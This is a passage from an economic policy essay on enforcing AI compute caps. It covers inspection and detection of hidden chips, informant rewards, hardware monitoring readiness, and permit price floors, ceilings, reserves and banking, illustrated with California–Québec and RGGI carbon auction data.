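The threat of destruction is also all or nothing. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a response to the AI Futures Project, objects that the plan has no procedure short of destruction for settling disputes between the two governments. A member of the project replied that transparency and the mutual threat would still improve on the present situation, even if countries had to handle disputes case by case. That may be true, but the threat is hard to believe for small violations, because neither government is likely to sacrifice its own data centres over 10,000 missing chips.

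### Whom to inspect

If large penalties have limits, the regulator has to raise the chance of detection. Random inspections work well at known sites because checking a small sample is enough to find a large discrepancy. IAPS's *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, a think-tank proposal for checking where exported chips end up, recommends visiting data centres at random, comparing the number of servers with the records and inspecting a few of them closely.

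Suppose a data centre has 10,000 servers on its books and 5% of them don't match their records. An inspector who checks 45 at random has a 90% chance of finding at least one false entry. If only 1% are false, the inspector has to check about 230 for the same chance. But the regulator can't visit every site every year. If it visits a quarter of them, the annual chance of detection is about 22%, just short of what a four-for-one penalty needs.

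Some regulators inspect past violators more often. The economist Winston Harrington showed in 1988 that this can produce more compliance from the same number of inspections. Suppose concealment is free, the penalty is four for one and inspections always find violations. Each year the regulator inspects 10% of most developers, chosen at random, and 25% of those it has caught in the past five years. A developer with a clean record evades, because 0.1 × 4 is less than 1, and is caught after ten years on average. It then complies for five years. It therefore complies a third of the time, and the average inspection rate is 15%. If the regulator inspected everyone at 15%, no developer would comply, because 0.15 × 4 is 0.6.

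This would be a poor result for a cap meant to prevent dangerous AI, because each developer's first violation would last ten years on average. Christoph's escalating penalties have the same weakness. If the penalty is four permits for the first offence and ten for the second, a developer with a 10% chance of being caught each year would violate the cap for about twenty years, on average, before paying the higher rate.

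Stranlund and Dhanda's argument against targeting companies according to their technology or costs does not rule out targeting past violators. A company that has cheated once may be better than others at hiding compute, which is a good reason to watch it more closely.

Informants can report violations that inspectors would miss. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) recommends whistleblowing, chip tracking and forensic accounting to catch developers who arrange their hardware to avoid registration. If each person who knows about a hidden data centre has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one will is about 40% when 50 people know and about 10% when only 10 do.

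Rewards for informants should raise the chance of detection. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10% to 30% of the money it collects in large cases. If a compute regulator paid 10% of a four-for-one penalty, someone who reported 100 missing permits when permits cost $3 million each would receive $120 million. The reward would double if the permit price doubled, so detection would probably rise along with the temptation to evade. The company would also have to pay more people more money to stay silent.

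Rewards for reporting evasion are weakest in the cases where they would help most. A bankrupt company has no money to fund a reward, and staff of a secret government project may face prison for speaking. Large rewards also attract false reports, which use up inspectors' time.

### How detectable is compute?

Many proposals rely on monitoring equipment that does not exist yet. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed 20 mechanisms for monitoring, verifying or restricting compute and rated how close each is to use. Some have a simple version that is ready and a stronger one that is not. The table gives examples.

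| Rating | Examples | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Deployable now | Physical inspection | Takes many inspectors and is not continuous |
| Deployable now | Cloud billing records | Miss chips that developers run themselves |
| Deployable now | Coarse power monitoring | Cannot tell AI from other heavy computing |
| Near term | Checks on chip location using signal delays | Need a network of trusted servers |
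| Needs research and development | Meters on the chip that count operations | No working prototype |
| Needs research and development | Cryptographic proof of what a training run did | Methods are still at an early stage |
| Speculative | Training that starts only when several parties approve it cryptographically | No prototype |

On-chip meters would help a permit scheme most, since they could count the FLOP that each permit covers. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop them, and another four years to get them into wide use. A regulator that started a scheme in 2027 would therefore have to manage without them until at least 2032. Location checks look much cheaper, at under $1 million for setup and several years of maintenance.

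The ratings measure readiness, not the chance of catching an evader. Software that recognises AI training from power use, network traffic and similar signals has reached 95% accuracy, but in tests where nobody was trying to fool it. Even that accuracy would produce many false alarms. Suppose 20 of 1,000 sites are secretly training AI, and the software misclassifies 5% of them and 5% of the honest sites. It would flag 19 of the 20 evaders, but also 49 honest sites. A flag is then a good reason to send an inspector, but not to impose a penalty. Ansari found no published estimate of false alarms for methods based on power use alone.

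Combining methods raises the chance of detection, as *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues, because an evader has to escape every one of them. Five independent methods with a 10% chance each have a 41% chance together. But a commenter on *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute* points out that this reasoning works only if a flag really means cheating. If each of the five methods wrongly flagged 2% of honest sites a year, together they would flag almost 10%.

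Past smuggling gives a very rough estimate of how much evasion comes to light without any of this equipment. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) found evidence in indictments and news investigations that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents had been diverted to China by the end of 2025. The estimated total is 290,000 to 1.6 million, with a median of 660,000, so the share discovered is about 45% at the median and under 20% at the high end. The chance of punishment was lower, because much of the smuggling was discovered too late to recover the chips and a news report does not itself impose a penalty.

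### Plan A's 98.5%

*Introducing Plan A* is far more optimistic. It estimates that the United States and China could track down 98.5% of existing AI chips, because most are in data centres that use as much electricity as whole power plants produce, and sales records from companies such as Nvidia and TSMC would lead to the rest.

The 98.5% figure should not be used as *d* in the formula. Most of the chips belong to companies that are not trying to hide them, so the share found is a poor measure of the chance of catching someone who is. If evaders had 1.5% of the chips and hid them all successfully, the regulator would still find 98.5%.

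The plan's own estimate for a determined evader, quoted in a comment under *Additional research for Plan A*, is more useful. It estimates that if China began diverting chips a year before the agreement, it could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute (an 80% interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The commenter gives the median as 1.5 million H100-equivalents. At the efficiency assumed earlier, that many chips could carry out fifteen training runs of 10²⁷ FLOP at once in under ten months.

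The planners accept some leakage because the hidden project would have far less compute than everyone else. They calculate that the project would take more than ten years to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. One of the planners replied that the 1.5 million figure does not account for later detection, but the commenter doubted this reading because the estimate already refers to evidence of a violation. The planners acknowledge that their team disagreed about hidden projects and that they remain very uncertain.

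Another objection came from a commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement, who argued that the US and Chinese governments could probably hide larger projects than anyone outside government, and also knew more about how to build advanced AI. If so, the average share of chips found is least informative about the two evaders that matter most to the plan.

### Large sites and scattered chips

A large data centre is hard to hide because it leaves many kinds of evidence. With cooling, 100,000 H100s draw about 140 megawatts, enough for a small city. They need a grid connection, construction crews and a large staff, and somebody has to sell the owner $3 billion worth of chips. A group of 100 chips draws about 140 kilowatts, no more than a supermarket. Fewer people know about it, and its purchases look like those of many other buyers.

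Scattered chips also take more inspections. One visit can cover 100,000 chips in a single building, but the same number spread across sites of 100 chips each would take 1,000 visits, even if the regulator knew every location.

So far, scattered chips have been of limited use for training the largest models. According to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the biggest decentralised training run has reached only about 0.1% of the scale of a frontier model. Ansari warns that training methods which need less communication between chips are improving quickly. Answering queries is already easier to divide up than training, because each group of chips can work on different requests. Scattered chips are therefore a bigger problem for a cap on all compute than for a cap on frontier training.

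Registration makes enforcement easier because the regulator only has to show that a chip is missing, not find it. Under Plan A, chip factories, buyers and data centres would all register and accept inspections, and owners would need permission to resell. If the registered owner of 1,000 chips can produce only 900, the regulator could charge the owner for the other 100. Inspectors could check known owners instead of searching every building in the country. This would not catch chips that were never registered, and the regulator would need a fair way to deal with theft and breakdowns.

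### Can compliance be cheaper than evasion?

Christoph wants to make compliance cheaper than evasion but gives no audit rate or penalty, so the numbers above are the only way to test that goal. It looks realistic at registered data centres. Meters and annual inspections should bring detection well above 25%, and a four-for-one penalty would then make evasion cost more than compliance at any permit price, for companies that can pay the penalty.

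For large unregistered sites, it is plausible but less certain. Several methods, each with a modest chance of detection, could together reach 25%, and the regulator could set a higher penalty multiple to allow for mistakes. The regulator would also need to add a fixed fine or hold executives liable in case the company couldn't pay the penalty.

The regulator probably can't meet the goal for small groups of unregistered chips. If the chance of detection were 2%, *m* would have to be 50. For the $30,000 chip in the earlier example, a penalty of 50 times the price of a year's permits would be about $1.3 million per chip. Few small owners could pay that for 100 chips, and a court might well refuse to order it. The regulator would do better to estimate how much compute it is missing and issue fewer permits to compensate. That would keep total use near the cap, but it would also raise the permit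 price, so honest companies would pay more because of the evasion, and a few more of them would be tempted to evade the cap themselves.

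## Should the permit price have a floor or a ceiling?

When the number of permits is fixed, the price can end up anywhere from zero to whatever the highest bidders will pay. Some regulators narrow that range. A reserve price, or floor, is the lowest price at which the seller will sell a permit. A price ceiling is a price at which the regulator sells as many extra permits as buyers want. A milder version is a limited reserve of extra permits that go on sale when the price reaches a set level.

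A floor, a ceiling and a limited reserve each change the supply curve, which shows how many permits are for sale at each price. Under a fixed cap, the curve is a vertical line at Q. A floor cuts off the bottom of the line. A ceiling turns the line horizontal at the top, so that further demand raises the number of permits instead of the price. A limited reserve adds one horizontal step, after which the line is vertical again.

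The table shows the effect when the regulator offers three permits to the eight developers from the earlier example under the highest-losing-bid rule. It assumes that nobody can evade the cap. Weak demand means every developer values a permit at half the original amount, and strong demand means twice the original amount.

| Rule | Weak demand | Original demand | Strong demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three permits, no price limits | 3 sold at 30 | 3 sold at 60 | 3 sold at 120 |
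| Floor of 40 | 2 sold at 40 | 3 sold at 60 | 3 sold at 120 |
| Ceiling of 90 | 3 sold at 30 | 3 sold at 60 | 5 sold at 90 |
| One reserve permit at 90 | 3 sold at 30 | 3 sold at 60 | 4 sold at 100 |

A regulator can combine a price floor with measures that adjust the supply of permits at higher prices. According to RGGI (2026), its carbon auctions in 2026 had a floor of $2.69 and a reserve of extra permits to be sold if the price rose above $18.22. The states could also withhold up to 7.28 million permits if the price was below $8.41.

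### Selling permits at the cost of evasion

When evasion cost 55 and the regulator sold three permits, a fourth developer evaded the cap. If the regulator sets a ceiling of 55, that developer can buy a permit instead. Four units of compute are in use either way, but with the ceiling all four users pay and the regulator knows who they are. The regulator collects 220, compared with 215 on average from three permits and a fine. The extra 5 is what the evader would have spent on concealment. A ceiling slightly below 55 would work better, because at exactly 55 the developer has no reason to prefer the permit.

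For a cap meant to restrain dangerous AI, knowing which data centres exist matters more than raising revenue from permits, because inspectors can check what a licensed data centre is training but can't check one they don't know about.

But the regulator has to estimate the cost of evasion, and an error in either direction causes problems. If evasion costs 45, nobody bids more than 45, so a ceiling of 55 has no effect and two developers evade. If it costs 80, a firm cap of three units would have held at a price of 60, so the ceiling adds a fourth unnecessarily.

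Critics object that a price ceiling lets compute use exceed the cap when demand is strongest. If permits were worth twice as much to every developer, seven of the eight would buy them at 55, and compute use would be more than twice the cap. Demand may well surge because AI has become much more capable, which is when a government would most want the cap to hold.

While enforcement is weak, the same seven developers would use the compute even without a ceiling, four of them in secret. If the regulator raised the chance of detection from 10% to 23%, evasion would cost 120, and a firm cap of three would hold even with doubled demand. But if the ceiling stayed at 55, the better enforcement would make no difference. A ceiling set to match the cost of evasion therefore has to rise as enforcement improves.

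### When does a fixed price beat a firm cap?

Economists usually approach this choice using *Prices vs. Quantities* (Weitzman, 1974). A regulator that knew everything could reach the same result by fixing either the price or the quantity. The paper examines which does less harm when the regulator is wrong about companies' costs.

In a compute scheme, the main cost of the cap is the value of the compute that companies give up. The regulator wants use to stop where the harm from one more chip-hour equals its value to the user minus the cost of supplying it. Suppose the regulator expects the two to be equal, at $3, when use reaches 10 billion chip-hours. For each further billion chip-hours, the value of the last hour falls by *v* dollars and the harm from it rises by *g* dollars.

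Now suppose each hour turns out to be worth *θ* dollars more than the regulator expected. The best response would be to raise use by *θ*/(*v* + *g*) billion chip-hours. A firm cap allows no increase. With the permit price fixed at $3, companies raise their use by *θ*/*v*, which is too much. Missing the best amount by *m* billion chip-hours costs ½ × (*v* + *g*) × *m*² billion dollars, so the fixed price does better than the cap by

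*θ*² × (*v* − *g*) / (2*v*²)

Averaging this over all the errors the regulator might make gives Weitzman's formula. A fixed price is better if *v* is larger than *g*, and a firm cap is better if *g* is larger. The table uses a *v* of $1 and a *θ* of $2.

| Rise in harm per billion chip-hours (*g*) | Best increase in use | Loss under a firm cap | Loss under a fixed price |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3.00 | 0.5 billion | $0.5 billion | $4.5 billion |
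| $0.33 | 1.5 billion | $1.5 billion | $0.2 billion |

Weitzman's examples of harm that rises steeply at a threshold include the level of pollution that just makes a river unfit for swimming and the level of defence that just neutralises an opponent's offence. AI might have a similar threshold if a developer could automate its own research above some amount of compute. That would favour a firm cap. Other harms, such as pollution from generating the electricity, probably grow roughly in step with compute, and a price limit suits those better.

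Nobody can yet draw the danger curve for AI. In Weitzman's model, uncertainty about the harm affects the choice between a firm cap and a fixed price only if it is related to uncertainty about the value. With AI the two are probably related, because a discovery that makes models more useful may also make them more dangerous. Suppose that in the second row of the table, whatever adds $2 to the value of an hour also adds $1 to its harm. The best increase is then only 0.75 billion chip-hours. The firm cap loses about $0.4 billion and the fixed price about $1 billion, which reverses their ranking in the table.

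If the value of compute hardly falls as use grows, as in Restrepo's model of the distant future, a small error in the price produces a large error in the quantity. Weitzman thought planners unsure of both slopes would often choose to set quantities because that is "better for avoiding very bad planning mistakes". This seems to me the strongest argument for a firm compute cap, since it doesn't require anyone to know where the threshold is.

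He also found that prices have an advantage when there are many producers, because a single price leads those with the lowest costs to produce most of the output. A cap with tradable permits has the same advantage.

Later work complicates the slope rule. *Taxes Versus Quantities Reassessed* disputes the common conclusion that taxes are better than quotas for climate policy, partly because both new technology and accumulated pollution last for years. Chips also last for years, so if the regulator sells an extra permit to build one in response to a shortage, that chip adds to compute long after the shortage ends.

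Countries may also choose differently when they act separately than when they act together. Weitzman (2019), in *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions*, found that each jurisdiction's best choice depends on its own slopes if the uncertainties are independent. A country that expects to suffer only half the harm from its own compute would count only half of *g*, and might choose a price limit even when a joint cap would be safer.

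### Combining a cap with price limits

A regulator can set both a floor and a ceiling. In *Effluent charges and licenses under uncertainty*, Roberts and Spence (1976) proposed tradable pollution licences under which a company pays a fixed charge for each unit it pollutes beyond its licences and receives a smaller fixed payment for each licence it doesn't use. Nobody will pay more than the charge for a licence or sell one for less than the payment, so the charge sets the ceiling and the payment sets the floor.

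In the chip-hour example, suppose demand could be $2 stronger or $2 weaker than expected. If harm rises by $3 per billion chip-hours, a floor of $1.50 and a ceiling of $4.50 produce exactly the best amount of compute in both cases. If harm rises by only $0.33, the best limits are $2.50 and $3.50. The faster harm rises, the further apart the limits should be, and the more the scheme resembles a firm cap. With more than two possible levels of demand, two limits can only approximate the ideal, but if the regulator chooses them well, they do at least as well as a firm cap or a fixed price.

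A limited reserve of permits is suitable when officials suspect that the danger rises sharply above a certain amount of compute. If they think that amount is 11 billion chip-hours, they could auction permits for 10 billion and keep 1 billion in reserve for when prices are high. Officials could also keep a firm limit on large training runs and put a ceiling on the price of compute for answering queries.

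### What a floor protects

A floor limits how much large bidders can gain by holding back. With a floor of 60, the two developers in the earlier auction could still split the ten permits, but they would pay 600 in total instead of zero.

Sometimes a floor removes the incentive to drop a bid. The large developer that wanted three of five permits gained 10 by dropping its third bid. If the floor is 40, dropping the bid leaves the price unchanged and cuts its profit from 90 to 80. Any floor above 35 is enough to make it keep the bid.

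A floor that is too high leaves useful permits unsold. If the regulator offers five permits to the original eight developers with a floor of 55, only four sell, although the next developer would have paid 50. A floor above the cost of evasion is worse. If evasion costs 15 and the floor is 30, all eight developers evade and the regulator sells nothing.

Governments that share a permit market also need to agree on price limits, because companies will buy wherever permits are cheapest. National Law Review's *UK and EU Conclude Negotiations on Linking Their Emissions Trading Systems* reports that the United Kingdom will drop its auction floor when it links its carbon market to the EU's, which is planned for January 2028. If the United States and China recognised each other's compute permits, the lower of their two ceilings would apply to both.

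### California's auctions and doubts about the future

The joint carbon auctions of California and Québec have a price floor that rises each year. In May 2025 the price fell to the floor for the first time since 2020 (S&P Global, *California-Quebec carbon auction clears at floor price for first time since 2020*, 2025). Three months later the auction sold out at a higher price (S&P Global, *California-Quebec carbon Q3 auction settles above expectations, fully sells out*, 2025).

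| Auction | Permits sold | Price |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 43.8 million of about 51 million | $25.87 (floor) |
| August 2025 | All 51.88 million | $28.76 |
| November 2025 | All | $28.32 |
| February 2026 | All 54.98 million | $27.94 (floor) |
| May 2026 | All 49.65 million | $28.81 |
| August 2026 | All 49.02 million | $32.48 |
| November 2026 | All 49.36 million | $32.88 |

The November 2025 price comes from the Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group. The next three results are in CARB's *California and Quebec release summary results from 46th joint cap-and-invest allowance auction* (2026) and its releases for the 47th and 48th auctions. Québec's environment ministry published the November 2026 result in *Results of the November 18, 2026 Québec and California Carbon Markets Auction* (2026).

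Companies probably needed about as many permits in August 2025 as in May, but the political outlook for the scheme had changed. In April, President Trump signed an executive order aimed at state carbon markets, and California was late settling its own rules. The commodity news site Czapp reports that permits then traded as low as $22.50, below the auction floor. By August the legislature was considering extending the scheme beyond 2030, and a broker told S&P Global that bidders had probably expected the extension to pass. The price had followed the same pattern in 2017, when an auction just after California renewed the scheme sold out at a record price, according to Fortune (2017).

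Doubt that the scheme will last lowers bids, because a permit is worthless if the scheme ends before its owner uses it. A permit that will be worth $40 if the scheme survives is worth about $30 today if the chance of survival is 75%. The effect is larger for permits that last many years. The five-year chip permit in the earlier example was worth about $99,600 at a steady $3 an hour. With a 20% chance each year that a new government would abolish the cap, it would be worth about $55,800.

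*Whither California's Cap-and-Trade Program? (2025)* estimates that California lost up to $3.6 billion in 18 months, and attributes low prices to persistent uncertainty. The estimate depends on a guess about what bidders would have paid without that uncertainty.

The trades at $22.50 also show that permits can trade below a reserve price. California refused to sell new permits for less than $25.87, but it did not offer to buy existing ones at that price, which a regulator would do under Roberts and Spence's scheme.

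California puts unsold permits back on sale after prices recover, and some of them contributed to the price's return to the floor in February 2026, according to S&P Global's *ET Highlights* (2026). Permits that stay unsold for more than two years go into a reserve for times of high prices. A compute regulator that wanted weak demand to tighten the cap permanently would have to cancel unsold permits instead.

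The Environmental Defense Fund suggests that the price rose in August 2026 because CARB had finalised its rules in May. Those rules also removed about 118 million permits from the budgets for 2027 to 2030, according to Mondaq's *California's Cap-and-Invest Overhaul and the Expansion of North America's Largest Carbon Market*. Since companies can save permits for later years, an expected shortage would raise the price even if nobody felt more certain that the scheme would survive.

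### RGGI's empty reserve

A limited reserve can run out quickly. In each of the past three years, RGGI's first auction of the year released millions of reserve permits, and the price was higher by September.

| Year | Reserve permits sold in March | March price | September price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 8.4 million | $16.00 | $25.75 |
| 2025 | 8.1 million | $19.76 | $22.25 |
| 2026 | 7.8 million | $24.99 | $37.65 |

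The 2024 and 2025 prices are from RGGI's March and September announcements in those years. The March 2026 figures are from Potomac Economics' *Market Monitor Report for Auction 71* (2026), and the September 2026 price is from *Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative's September auction raises over $1 billion for investments* (Courtin, Goodman and Brindle, 2026).

In March 2026 the reserve increased supply by 43%, but the price finished well above the $18.22 trigger. It would presumably have been higher without the extra permits. In June the reserve was empty and the price reached $35, so a permit bought in March had gained 40% in value. Investors bought 43% of the permits in the March auction, so some of the extra permits were probably held for later instead of going to companies that were short. A compute regulator could reduce this problem by spreading its reserve over the year, or by selling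 reserve permits only for immediate use.

Once the reserve was gone, traders had to guess what the states would do. On 8 May RGGI announced that it was monitoring the market, and the price fell to $37 because traders feared intervention, according to Xpansiv's *RGGI Market Update* (2026). Traders then concluded that the states had few options, and the price climbed to about $45 before the June auction. A published rule for releasing permits would have reduced this guesswork.

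Caiazza, a critic of the scheme, reports in *RGGI Is Running Out of Gas* that the states later added about 3.5 million permits from set-aside accounts to the September auction and planned to add 2.2 million to the next. Caiazza also cites a futures price above $47 in November.

The New York state agencies DEC and NYSERDA announced that from 2027 there will be two reserves of up to about 11.75 million permits each, one triggered at a price of $19.50 and the other at $29.25. If prices stay near their November level, both will sell out. Together they would add a third to that year's cap of 69.8 million tons. In *RGGI auction sets new highs, demonstrates need for climate and justice reforms*, the environmental group Acadia Center had already objected to a much earlier release, at $13, on the grounds that it undermined the scheme's environmental integrity. A compute reserve that large would be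 hard to reconcile with a cap chosen for safety, unless the regulator had set the initial number of permits low enough to leave room for it.

### Saving permits for later years

Letting companies save permits, known as banking, smooths prices without adding to the total supply. Suppose the cap is 10 billion chip-hours in each of two years, the elasticity of demand is 1 and supplying a chip-hour costs $3. Without banking, permits would sell for $3 in the first year and $9 in the second if demand doubled. If companies expect this and can bank permits, they buy more than they use in the first year and save the rest for the second. Ignoring interest, the price is then $6 in both years.

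However, compute use is then about 6.7 billion chip-hours in the first year and 13.3 billion in the second, a third above that year's cap. The timing of carbon dioxide emissions matters little because the damage depends mainly on the total that builds up in the atmosphere, but the timing of compute use could matter a great deal for AI, since the saved chip-hours would be enough for more than four training runs of 10²⁷ FLOP, all in the year when demand was strongest.

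Large stores of permits build up in practice. According to market-monitor figures cited in Caiazza's *The RGGI Dilemma*, in mid-2026 investors held about 37 million RGGI permits beyond what companies needed for compliance. That is more than half of the 2027 cap.

Banking also undermines a ceiling. If the regulator will sell any number of permits for $6 today and traders expect them to be worth $9 next year, the traders will keep buying until they no longer expect to make a profit. The regulator could prevent this by making permits sold at the ceiling expire at the end of the year.

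Letting developers save permits for later years is less risky when the cap grows quickly. Under Plan A, the cap grows fourfold each year, so even a full year's saved permits would add only 25% to the next year's supply. Under a constant or shrinking cap, a regulator worried about surges could limit how many saved permits each developer may use in a year. Developers would then save fewer permits, and prices would swing more from year to year.
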